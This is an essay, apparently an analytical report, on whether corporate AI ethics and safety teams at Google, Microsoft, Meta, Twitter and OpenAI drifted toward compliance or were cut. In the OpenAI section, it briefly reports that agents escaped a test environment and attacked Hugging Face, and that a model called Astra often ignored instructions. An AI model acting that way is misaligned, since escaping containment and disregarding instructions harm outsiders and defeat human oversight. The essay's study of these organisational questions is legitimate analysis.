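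Drift is harder to detect when ethics staff raise only the concerns that managers are likely to accept. Suppose an ethics team raises 40 concerns in its first year and product managers act on 10 of them. In its third year it raises only 15, all chosen because managers are likely to agree, and they act on 12. The success rate has risen from 25% to 80%, and the company could truthfully report that it now follows most of its ethics team's advice. To detect this change, a researcher would need to know which concerns staff noticed and decided not to raise. Companies are unlikely to have a record of these, so the researcher would probably have to interview staff.

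### What a lawyer's "no" can do

One person interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues thought the legal department was the best ally that ethics staff could have. If a single lawyer says that regulation requires something, this person explained, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Nobody in the study claimed comparable power for an ethics team. Critics, by contrast, often treat a move toward legal work as the clearest sign that an ethics programme has strayed from its purpose.

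The interviewee had good reason to notice the difference, because the company had laid off a senior full-time employee in AI ethics and the interviewee was continuing some of that person's work as a volunteer. A company can dismiss its ethics staff and carry on much as before, but it still has to deal with the regulator. In terms of the H × a example, a credible legal threat raises the share of the harm that the company expects to bear, and it is the lawyer who tells executives so.

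Still, this is one person's general description, not an account of a particular launch that a lawyer stopped. Ahlawat and colleagues did not seek out legal or policy staff, who might have described occasions when executives found a more accommodating lawyer. A lawyer's veto works only when a rule supports it. In the invented launch, the lawyer could insist on equal error rates but could do nothing about the missing page.

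Three other people in the same study described a drawback of legal power. They said that much of their teams' work had moved to compliance, and that too little of it now went to explaining AI decisions or giving users more control. One, who had worked on transparency before the move, felt that the team was now doing the right thing for the business "and not for the people who are actually going to be using these products". These accounts are the closest the interviews come to direct evidence of drift, because they describe a change over time in what a team works on. But they rely on three people's memories, which nobody checked against the teams' plans or budgets.

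Legal requirements therefore seem to give ethics staff more power over fewer subjects. Whether the public benefits depends on what the staff would have achieved without them. If a team goes from ten projects that product managers ignore to three that product managers must carry out, it has probably become more useful, even if its members miss the other seven. But if product managers were already acting on five of the ten, the change is a loss unless the three required projects prevent much more harm.

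### What product managers think they decide

Ethics staff in these studies generally saw product managers as the people with the power to decide. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries, all of whom used generative AI at work or were building it into products.

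The managers saw themselves as "guardrails" who keep a team within standards set by someone more senior, not as gatekeepers who decide whether an ethically doubtful product goes ahead. At larger companies, some assumed that specialist teams had already dealt with the ethics. Because one tool had been through so much bureaucracy, one manager trusted that colleagues had approved it. If ethics staff leave the decision to the product manager, and the product manager trusts that ethics staff have made it, a product can pass through every stage without anyone deciding whether it should exist.

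Incentives had the same effect. One manager said promotions depended on shipping products, so a rule that stopped a launch without telling people how to proceed would be a disaster. In the survey, 77% said a lack of clarity about what "responsibility" looked like was a challenge for them or their team. About four in five had taken at least one step toward responsible use, most often protecting private data (47%). Only 30% had tested for bias, and 14% had done adversarial testing, or red-teaming.

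Respondents were more likely to report each of these steps if they also reported committed leaders, ethical principles or a policy on generative AI. The largest association was between having such a policy and doing adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.4. Smith and colleagues describe this as making the practice fourteen times more likely, but odds are not probabilities. If 5% of people at companies without a policy did such testing, the odds would be 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 14.4 gives a share of about 43% at companies with a policy. That share is between eight and nine times as large, which is still a very strong association.

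These responses don't show that writing a policy leads to testing. A company that already has a testing team may write a policy to describe its work, and a company with a serious product risk may do both. The same people reported both the policy and the practice, so respondents who think well of their employer may have overstated both. Only about half described themselves as product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Google funded the research, and a large technology company, which did not see the answers, helped recruit the interviewees.

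Clear incentives were associated with the more demanding steps, such as audits and bias tests, but not significantly with protecting data or documenting a system. A manager can take the last two steps alone and without slowing a launch. This fits the finding by Ahlawat and colleagues that measuring problems is easier than fixing them, though some measurement also needs money and support from senior managers.

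Observing people at work avoids some of the problems of interviewing them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers sat in on meetings at one technology organisation during 2023. They attended three meetings of the AI governance team, eight meetings of project teams and four working sessions between a governance specialist and a data scientist, and also held five formal interviews. The organisation wanted help in getting all its staff to adopt responsible AI (RAI) processes. The researchers found that many practitioners resisted using the RAI tools or saw no connection with their own work, and that this mattered more than improving the tools. A programme with good forms and willing specialists can still have little effect if developers think it doesn't apply to their work.

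### Two accounts of the privacy office

Privacy staff faced many of these difficulties before AI ethics staff did, and researchers disagree about how well they handled them. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan gave a fairly hopeful account in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). According to the summary in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, they found that vague privacy laws made companies rely on their own experts' judgment, which gave leading privacy professionals independence and power. Some used these to go beyond what the law required, bringing privacy to the attention of boards, introducing internal audits and placing expertise within business units.

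Ari Ezra Waldman reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Industry Unbound* (2021). According to Ahlawat and colleagues, Waldman found that companies limited contact between privacy staff and product teams and prioritised features that made money. The privacy staff produced documents and followed procedures, but their work served the companies' interest in collecting data. Waldman used Edelman's theory to explain how this could satisfy the law. For example, European data protection law allows a company to process personal data for any of six reasons. One is the company's "legitimate interests", which the law describes so loosely that company lawyers can easily define the term in the company's favour.

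In both accounts, vague law gives power to the people who interpret it inside companies. The accounts differ partly because Bamberger and Mulligan focused on leading professionals and the standing they had won, while Waldman focused on what happened when privacy staff tried to influence products. Both could be right about the same company. Its chief privacy officer might address the board every quarter and interpret the law generously, while an engineer adds a tracking feature without the privacy office knowing.

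Timing may also matter, because Europe's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, between the two books. When a law is vague and companies fear embarrassment, an expert with good judgment may be more useful than a checklist. Once a detailed law calls for many records, the same expert may spend much more time producing them. That change would be drift, but two books with different methods can't establish that it happened.

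Waldman's approach is better for judging whether a programme protects the public, because a privacy officer's standing is only useful if it changes what the company does with data. Bamberger and Mulligan's account still gives reason to doubt that precise rules are always best. An AI law that listed every required test might remove the discretion that good ethics staff use to deal with harms legislators did not foresee. That discretion would work against the public if the person using it mainly wanted to protect the company, so it matters whom the company appoints and whether they can influence the product.

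Some designers who study how people use products also try to win support for people whom a product serves badly by describing them as an untapped market. Ahlawat and colleagues borrow the phrase "soft resistance" for such tactics, which may look feeble to outsiders but radical to coworkers. Small changes made this way can add up, but the designer still has to find a group worth selling to.

### Who agreed to talk

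The four main interview studies of AI staff, by Rakova, Ali, Ahlawat and Smith and their colleagues, include 102 interviews in total. These may not be with 102 different people, because the researchers kept most identities secret and often recruited through personal contacts and referrals. The interviews are good evidence that certain obstacles exist, especially where people in different jobs describe the same one, but they can't show what share of companies have them.

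Many people also refused to take part. Ali and colleagues contacted over 150 people to get 25 interviews. Some declined because of non-disclosure agreements, and others because company lawyers had advised against it. These refusals could bias the results in either direction, since the people with the worst stories may have signed the strictest agreements, but those with a grievance may have been keener to talk. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed people during a period of layoffs, and several participants lost their jobs shortly before or after taking part. Participants may well have described their teams as more fragile than they would have two years earlier.

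Most of the interviewees worked on ethics programmes, not safety programmes. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Staff there may have more influence, because some executives talk about catastrophic risk themselves. Staff may also face even greater pressure to launch products.

In each main study, researchers interviewed participants during a single period, which is the most serious weakness for the question of drift. Comparing the studies by date is not a reliable way to find a trend. In 2019, 11 of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed were doing the work as volunteers. In 2023, 5 of the 26 in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues were volunteers or contractors. The field may have become more professional, but the first study covered 19 organisations, the second covered eight, and the researchers recruited in different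 ways, so the difference could come entirely from who was interviewed.

A better design is to interview the same people more than once. Deng and colleagues review one such study, in which Emmanuelle Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. In the second interviews, the practitioners thought that people in general had come to take AI ethics more seriously. The review also lists Vaast's study among those in which practitioners feared that their ethics procedures were becoming a box-ticking exercise. Both changes could happen together, because companies usually add paperwork when managers take a subject more seriously. To find out whether the products improved, the study would also have had to examine the products in both years.

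## Ethics teams at Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter

Interviewers usually have to hide company names, so readers can't match a complaint to a particular reorganisation. But for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Twitter, leaks and company announcements show what happened to named teams and when. The dates are more reliable than the reasons given, because companies and their former employees usually explained the same event differently.

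### A plain cut at Twitter

Twitter had a team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability, led by Rumman Chowdhury, an engineering director. The team audited Twitter's algorithms, and the company dropped a tool that automatically cropped pictures after the team found bias in it. Chowdhury also ran a contest that rewarded outsiders for finding bias in an algorithm, which Gizmodo called the first of its kind.

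Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that Twitter's ethics team knew Musk meant to get rid of it and rushed out months of research in the weeks before he took over. Twitter dismissed the entire team during mass layoffs in early November, according to VentureBeat's *Why Meta and Twitter's AI and ML layoffs matter*. Chowdhury later complained that people mistook scientific work for part of a "woke liberal agenda", in remarks quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023). Twitter no longer had an active press office to give its side.

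This was a cut rather than drift. The team had changed a product and published unwelcome findings, so it would have done well on at least two of the six signs, but it was still cut. The signs describe what a programme does, and a new owner may not want that work to continue.

### Research and review at Google

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on software for military drones. Jen Gennai, who helped write them, set up the Responsible Innovation team that year to apply them. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the team's specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice worked with product and engineering teams. In March 2019 Google also announced a council of external experts, but dissolved it about a week later, before it had done any work, after employees objected to one of the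 members.

A separate group in Google's research division, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, published research on the harms of AI. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru objected. She said Google then fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* links her departure to the paper, whereas Bove links it to her criticism of Google's record on diversity, an explanation Google disputed.

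In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, saying she had broken its rules on handling company files. It also put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described this as an attempt to stabilise the teams. Croak was a vice president of engineering, so the change did not put the research side under lawyers or publicists.

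The dispute over the paper is the clearest case in the four histories of a company trying to keep an unfavourable finding out of print. The paper criticised a technology that Google was developing, and Google employed its authors to study such problems. But one paper can't show a trend. By this measure, Google drifted if it blocked or softened more of its researchers' papers after 2020 than before, and checking that would require Google's own records of publication reviews.

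Gennai's review team lasted longer. It did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* describes it as a small team in the office of compliance and integrity, part of the company's global affairs department. In January 2024 Gennai suddenly left her post and Google split the team. About 10% of the staff stayed and 90% moved to trust and safety, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

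On the organisation chart, the move looks like the reverse of drift, since most of the staff left a compliance office. Trust and safety staff deal with the abuse of products, so the move may have brought the reviewers closer to actual harm. It may also have left too few people to check whether products breached the principles. The total of 500 reviews doesn't show which happened. To judge that, we would need Google to say how many reviews changed a launch before and after the split. Google has also since rewritten the principles, so passing a review against them no longer means quite the same thing.

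### Microsoft's design team and its rule-making office

Microsoft had a central Office of Responsible AI that wrote rules and a smaller Ethics and Society team that helped designers follow them. The team sat in the part of the company that built AI services and had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. One former employee told Platformer that colleagues would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies". The team's job was to show them how. It designed a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harm a product might do while they could still change its design.

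In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others within the company. Platformer's recording of the meeting shows John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explaining that the chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would. He also said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of the work moving into product teams. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft closed what was left of the team, during layoffs of about 10,000 people.

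Most of the change had therefore happened five months before the closure that made the news. The company said publicly that it had spent years building responsible AI into its engineering. Montgomery, a manager, had said in private that leaders wanted to ship products faster. Both explanations can be true, but Montgomery's deserves more weight on timing, because he was speaking to people whose jobs were changing and presumably did not expect journalists to hear it.

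The published numbers don't show whether the rule-making office grew while the design team shrank. 80 Level's *Microsoft has reportedly laid off the entire ethical AI team* quotes the company as saying that it had increased the office's "scale and scope" and put more people on this work in product teams. Microsoft told Fortune that "hundreds" of employees worked on AI ethics, including those in the office. That is many more than 30, but it may include engineers who spend only a few hours a week on the subject, and it doesn't separate out the office's own staff.

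In 2022, in one of its last projects, Microsoft's design team tested Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from written prompts. The team found that a prompt with just an artist's name and a medium could produce work almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. It proposed blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work. Team members were worried about artists' livelihoods, but their memo also warned of "negative PR to Microsoft" and damage to its brand. The same memo would look like evidence of drift if it had come from the communications department. Microsoft could be criticised for keeping the staff who protect the company and dismissing those who protected the public, but the memo complicates that criticism because the design team was trying to do both.

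Employees said Microsoft adopted neither proposal before releasing the tool in several test countries. The company said it had modified the tool to address the concerns. So even an outsider who has read the memo can't be sure how much power the team had.

In 2026 Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI was still reviewing sensitive uses while product teams did most of the other work, roughly as Montgomery had promised. The company's transparency report for that year also supports a rough comparison with 2022, because it covers the two image generators whose developers tightened a filter after the trampoline prompt.

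Those developers did not name copying an artist's style among the main risks. We would expect a company that relies on rules to give this concern less attention, because the law on it was unsettled and most of the people harmed were not customers. The omission is only weak evidence that this happened, since a company chooses its own examples for a public report and Microsoft may already have had a routine safeguard for artists by then.

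Microsoft's case is best described as a transfer followed by a cut. The office has not clearly drifted, since it wrote rules before 2023 and still writes them. But the programme as a whole lost its central group of people who started from a design and asked whom it might hurt. The main open question is whether product teams now ask that as often, and it can't be answered by counting reviews.

### Meta's early adviser

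Meta, then called Facebook, began two ethics programmes in 2018. Margaret Stewart, a vice president who had trained as a designer, founded one of them, the Responsible Innovation team. In *Breadth & depth*, Stewart (2021) compared the team to a family doctor who sees the whole patient early and refers particular problems to specialists. Product teams could bring rough ideas to Responsible Innovation's office hours or to a workshop, where they might meet a philosopher, a filmmaker and people the product could affect. Privacy and safety staff reviewed products separately before launch.

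The team's head, Zvika Krieger, wanted product groups to consult the team early enough to ask whether Facebook should build a product at all. Axios' *Facebook's new plan to nip product misuse in the bud* (2021) quotes him as saying that a request for an ethics check a week before launch is "not a real engagement". In one case, the team advised Facebook Dating not to let users filter people by race, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

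Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, a few months after the company's first fall in revenue since it went public. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, reported that the team had about two dozen members and that Meta expected to reassign most of them but did not guarantee them jobs. Meta said it preferred teams for specific issues, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*. Six months later, Meta told Fortune that most of the members were still at the company and working directly with product teams.

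Other teams may well have absorbed most of the team's work. Somebody who knows how harassers exploit a feature can probably do more good working beside the engineers building it. Krieger's question of whether a product should exist is much harder to absorb. An employee whose manager runs a product is badly placed to argue against its existence, and a team that handles one issue has no reason to raise the question. The reviews by privacy and safety specialists were already separate from the team, so they continued after it closed. Like Microsoft, the company closed the central team that advised early and kept checks closer to launch.

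### Meta's Responsible AI team and the turn toward compliance

Meta's other programme comes closest to a documented case of drift. In April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the company asked an AI director, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, to examine how its algorithms affected society. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) draws on repeated interviews with him, and on interviews with executives and current and former employees. He started with five people and a vague mandate. The group discussed reducing political polarisation by hiding comments with extreme opinions until users clicked to see them, and hoped eventually to be able to stop projects that broke its guidelines. But it had little money, and many of its ideas were not carried out.

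In late August 2018 President Trump and other Republicans accused technology companies of bias against conservatives. Three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, held his first meeting with Quiñonero since the group began. Bias in algorithms became the group's top priority, and the group got more money and staff. Mike Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer, also expected Congress to pass laws against algorithmic discrimination. In 2020 the group merged with a data privacy group to form the Responsible AI team.

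The team built Fairness Flow, a tool that let engineers check whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people. In 2021 nobody who worked on the news feed or advertising had to use it. The policy department, by contrast, did stop launches. A former researcher told Hao that policy staff once blocked a model for detecting medical misinformation because it affected conservatives more than liberals. This contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidance, under which a model should flag more posts from whichever side posted more misinformation.

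Facebook denied working on bias to protect its growth or prepare for regulation, and said it built the team "because it was the right thing to do". A spokesperson for the policy department said the reported cases of interference were isolated and that journalists had mischaracterised them.

If Hao's account is right, the programme began to drift within about five months. A political threat determined what the group worked on and how its budget was spent. The loss was limited because the group had mostly produced ideas in those five months, and because testing models for bias can prevent discrimination. In 2019 the US housing department accused the company of using data on traits such as race to decide who saw housing advertisements. Four years later, Meta (2023) listed preventing bias in the delivery of advertisements among its responsible AI projects for the year. A lawsuit may have pushed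 the team to work on a harm that few users would have noticed, as the H × a example suggests it could.

In June 2022, Meta broke up its central AI organisation and moved its Responsible AI team into a group called Social Impact (Meta, 2022). By October 2023 the team had shrunk from nearly 40 people to about 25 and had turned toward compliance, according to Benzinga's *Meta's Bold AI Push Comes At Significant Cost*. One insider described the team's purpose as making sure that "we don't break any laws or get sued again". Jerome Pesenti, who had run the AI organisation, said the shift began in 2022 and called it "reasonable".

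Benzinga's article is a poor source because it is a partly AI-written summary of a report by Insider. Pesenti's comment is the best evidence in it, since he spoke under his own name and had no obvious reason to invent a change he approved of. But he left Meta in mid-June 2022, so he can have seen only the start of the change. The team still published work, including more than 20 "system cards" that explained how Facebook and Instagram recommend content. Producing documents is one of the signs of drift, though these told users things the company could have kept private.

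On 20 October 2023, Meta wrote in a document for the British government's AI safety summit that it continued to invest in its Responsible AI team. Four weeks later it split up the team. Kaur (2023) reported in *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups* that most members went to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure. The company said it wanted them closer to the development of its main products.

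Schroepfer had told Hao that product teams take on more of the work as a field matures, but that "the central team is still needed" to keep up with new research. By that standard, Meta closed the team too early, because generative AI was changing faster in 2023 than bias testing had been in 2018. Meta had a different chief technology officer by then, and he may simply have disagreed with Schroepfer.

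Michael Bennett of Northeastern University offered another explanation in TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. He thought Meta might be preparing for new laws and have less use for internal ethics advice. That is hard to reconcile with the report that the team already did mostly compliance work. If it did, Meta sent compliance staff to work with engineers, and the team's last reorganisation partly reversed its drift toward compliance. If Bennett is right, somebody in the legal department took over the duties the team left behind. Researchers could check by finding out who ran Fairness Flow in 2024 and whether a bad result could delay a product.

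In September 2025, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, criticised Meta's plan to have AI carry out risk assessments of new products and features (*Does Meta Care About User Safety?*). Automation could let Meta check small changes that nobody had time to look at before. It could also produce thousands of completed assessments that no person has read, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which was happening.

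### The six signs applied

| Sign | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Reviewers moved from compliance to trust and safety in 2024 | The team inside AI development closed and the rule-making office stayed | Responsible AI went from the AI organisation to Social Impact, then to product groups | Engineering until the end |
| What triggers work | Products that might breach the 2018 principles | Designs, for the closed team; releases and sensitive uses, for the office | A broad concern, then a political threat, then legal risk | Audits of the company's own algorithms |
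| Power over launches | Unknown | Disputed in the one detailed case | Advice and optional tests, while policy staff could block a model | At least one product dropped |
| Output | Over 500 reviews in 2023, with unknown results | Reviews, documents and some changed products | A testing tool and system cards | Audits and a changed product |
| Unfavourable findings | Managers tried to stop a paper | A journalist obtained the memo on artists | Unknown | Published |
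| Budget | Unknown | Design team from about 30 to 7 to none; office unknown | Responsible AI from 5 to nearly 40, then about 25, then dispersed | Cut to nothing |

Meta's Responsible AI team is the only one for which several signs moved towards drift on known dates, and some of that evidence is second-hand. The row on power over launches matters most but has the fewest entries. Companies announce reorganisations, and staff numbers leak, but a list of launches that an ethics team delayed is less likely to become public because it would embarrass the managers who had wanted to go ahead.

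### Why closures dominate the record

These four companies are in the news because something happened to their ethics teams. Suppose 40 companies each have such a team, and over five years ten close it, ten let it turn into a branch of the legal department and 20 carry on much as before. Journalists will write about the ten closures, and their readers will think that ethics teams usually close, although three-quarters survived. Readers will hear nothing about the ten that drifted, because journalists have no event to report when a team's work changes but its name and staff stay the same. News reports therefore probably exaggerate how often companies close these teams and miss much of the drift.

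Repeated coverage also makes the closures seem more numerous than they were. In March 2023 the Financial Times published a round-up of cuts to responsible AI teams, including one at Amazon's streaming service, Twitch. Bove noted that other publications had reported many of these cuts first. Microsoft's closure of one team, which had about seven members at the time, appeared in Platformer, then in the round-up, then in Bove's article about the round-up, and again in TechTarget's November story about Meta.

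Coverage of these teams tends to mention their routine work only as background. For example, the figure of 500 reviews at Google came from the company's own annual report, and OODA Loop repeated it in a story about the team's break-up.

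## Safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic

Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI broke up three teams that worked on the consequences of advanced AI and merged its remaining safety staff with its researchers. The Financial Times reported that the company had broken up a fourth team, which OpenAI denies. Several people who left OpenAI or Anthropic have explained why under their own names. Most say the companies move too fast, or that nobody should be building advanced AI the way it is built now. Hardly any complain that lawyers or publicists took over their work.

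### A promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who ran the company's research on alignment, the effort to make AI act according to human goals, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

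Companies seldom put a number on a safety team's budget, one of the six signs of drift, but OpenAI did. The promised 20% was less than it sounds, because it applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and the company kept buying more. If it had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, a team using all 20 promised units at once would have had 2% of the total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while safety research's share of its computing power fell sharply.

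The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work more deeply into its research. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat" to new products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and later that month Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received the share it was promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

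This looks like a broken promise followed by a transfer. It isn't drift toward protecting the company, since nobody reported that the researchers had begun to write documents for lawyers.

More safety researchers left that summer. Fortune (2024) listed eight, drawing on the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit OpenAI in the spring. One was John Schulman, a co-founder who took over alignment research from Leike before moving to Anthropic. Schulman said publicly that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to the field, so the departures cannot all be counted as protests.

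### Readiness and company culture

Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, the team thought about policies to help both the company and society. Brundage left in October 2024, saying his research would have more effect from outside. He also said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, a view he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find controversial. OpenAI disbanded the team.

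Engineers who test models can continue that work in another department. It is much harder to reassign the job of asking whether the whole company is ready, just as it was hard at Meta to reassign the question of whether a product should exist. OpenAI could break up a team with that job, keep employing all its members, and still have nobody assessing the company's readiness.

The Mission Alignment team came next and lasted sixteen months, until February 2026. OpenAI reassigned its seven members and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". A history on a personal blog, *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), calls it the successor to Superalignment, and Intelligibberish's *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (2026) counts it as the second alignment team that OpenAI eliminated. Both descriptions seem to be errors caused by the team's name. When Altman announced Achiam's post in September 2024, the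 job was to work across the company so that its culture and other parts suited its mission. That work is useful, and closing the team may have been a mistake, but the team did not research how to control models. Counting its closure as the same kind of loss as Superalignment's makes the trend look more regular than it was.

### Safety joins research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left as the company merged its safety and research organisations. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that chief research officer Mark Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was Vice President of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety staff under a research leader.

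The Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, was the next to change. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain. The newspaper had described much the same arrangement and did not withdraw its report.

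The two sides mostly agree about who does what, but disagree about whether specialists who share a boss are still a team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so this does not look like a simple cut. The worry is that no single team now looks at all the risks together. A model might be only fairly good at hacking and at improving its own code, and each specialist might pass it, even though the two abilities together are more dangerous than either alone. Jain could catch this, but also has to run the rest of the safety organisation. Finding out whether anybody below Jain still writes a single assessment covering every risk could settle much of the argument.

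There is a good case for merging safety with research. Researchers decide how to train a model, and safety staff who first see the finished model can do little except test it and add filters. A few weeks before the reported change to the Preparedness team, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A review before launch would have come too late to stop the attack, because it happened during testing. Safety staff who share a boss with researchers may also find it easier to get computing power than Leike did. The new arrangement also makes a named person responsible for safety. Kalev and colleagues found that assigning responsibility was important when employers tried to diversify their management.

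But that person is also responsible for research. When safety and research have separate leaders, a safety chief who wants another month of tests can argue with the research chief in front of their superior, who then has to choose. An executive who holds both jobs may weigh the question alone and leave no record. Anyone who asks for the extra month must also explain why the model will be late.

The case against seems stronger unless staff have another way to appeal. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards to the company's leaders, could provide one if it includes people who don't report to Glaese and hears from staff who disagree with their managers. An organisation chart can't show whether it meets those conditions. But the safety staff moved to research, not to the legal or communications department, so the reporting line doesn't support the charge of drift toward compliance.

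At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. A defender of the merged programme could cite this decision, but the reason for it is unclear. One account is that Astra failed the company's own safety tests. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports instead that OpenAI thought the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. Ignoring instructions is dangerous in an agent that can act on other people's computers, but it is also a good commercial reason not to sell the agent. The cancellation came after two months of bad publicity about escaped agents, when OpenAI had much more to lose from another accident. It shows that the company could stop a launch in those conditions, but not who asked for the cancellation or whether they would have succeeded a year earlier.

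Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in August 2026. The job involved thinking about the risks and consequences of increasingly powerful AI, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, which counts Bakalar among a string of departing safety leaders. This description doesn't establish that Bakalar ran tests, reviewed launches or managed people who did, so we can infer very little about drift from the departure.

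### The man who wrote the safety reports

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The Atlantic published his essay *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* on 3 October 2026.

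Few people were better placed than Robinson to know whether OpenAI's safety reports had turned into publicity, but his main complaint was about what the company calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable. His example was the attack on Hugging Face. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

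He also wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. This is one of the easier claims in the essay to check, because the employment histories of OpenAI's safety staff could be reviewed. It covers only the people he met, but someone who worked on 12 launches should have met most of the relevant people.

Defenders of iterative deployment can answer that public use reveals faults no laboratory would find, and that it is better to find them while models are fairly weak. Aviation learned much from crashes. Engineers also understand reactors far better than anyone understands a large AI model, so there is less knowledge on which to base slow planning for AI. The main disagreement is over whether the next failure will be small enough to learn from. Robinson can accept that trial and error worked for chatbots and still think it unsuitable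 for agents that break into other companies' computers. The Hugging Face attack supports his view, because an error OpenAI made before release harmed an outsider.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was strengthening security in its testing environments, training models to complete tasks responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. These measures may all be sensible, but Robinson was criticising the habit of improving safeguards after a failure. Pusateri answered that criticism more directly when he said that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Astra is an example from the same week.

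When Robinson considered whether he should have stayed to press for changes, he wrote that he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Selznick described organisations whose daily problems crowd out their purpose, and here the daily problem was the next launch. Speed could produce drift without anyone wanting it. A safety report is due when the model comes out, while a better way of containing agents during tests can wait until after the launch. A team that is short of time will finish the report, and after enough launches it may mainly produce reports. Robinson doesn't make this argument, but his account fits it.

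He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his alone. Hiring the firm does not discredit his account, but it is a reason to give more weight to the essay's details than to the word "broken". The essay also reflects badly on his own work, which counts in its favour. He included himself among those who had been too busy, when he could have said that the reports he oversaw were excellent and other people ignored them.

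### Three dismissals

Two days before the essay appeared, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers. Reporters have found no connection with Robinson's resignation. OpenAI accused the researchers of handling information "outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organisation. It named them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, citing anonymous sources. OpenAI did not confirm the names.

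Greg Casar, a member of Congress, said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) notes that this was Casar's description, and that the early coverage did not establish what the researchers had shared or who received it. The coverage also included no statement from the three researchers.

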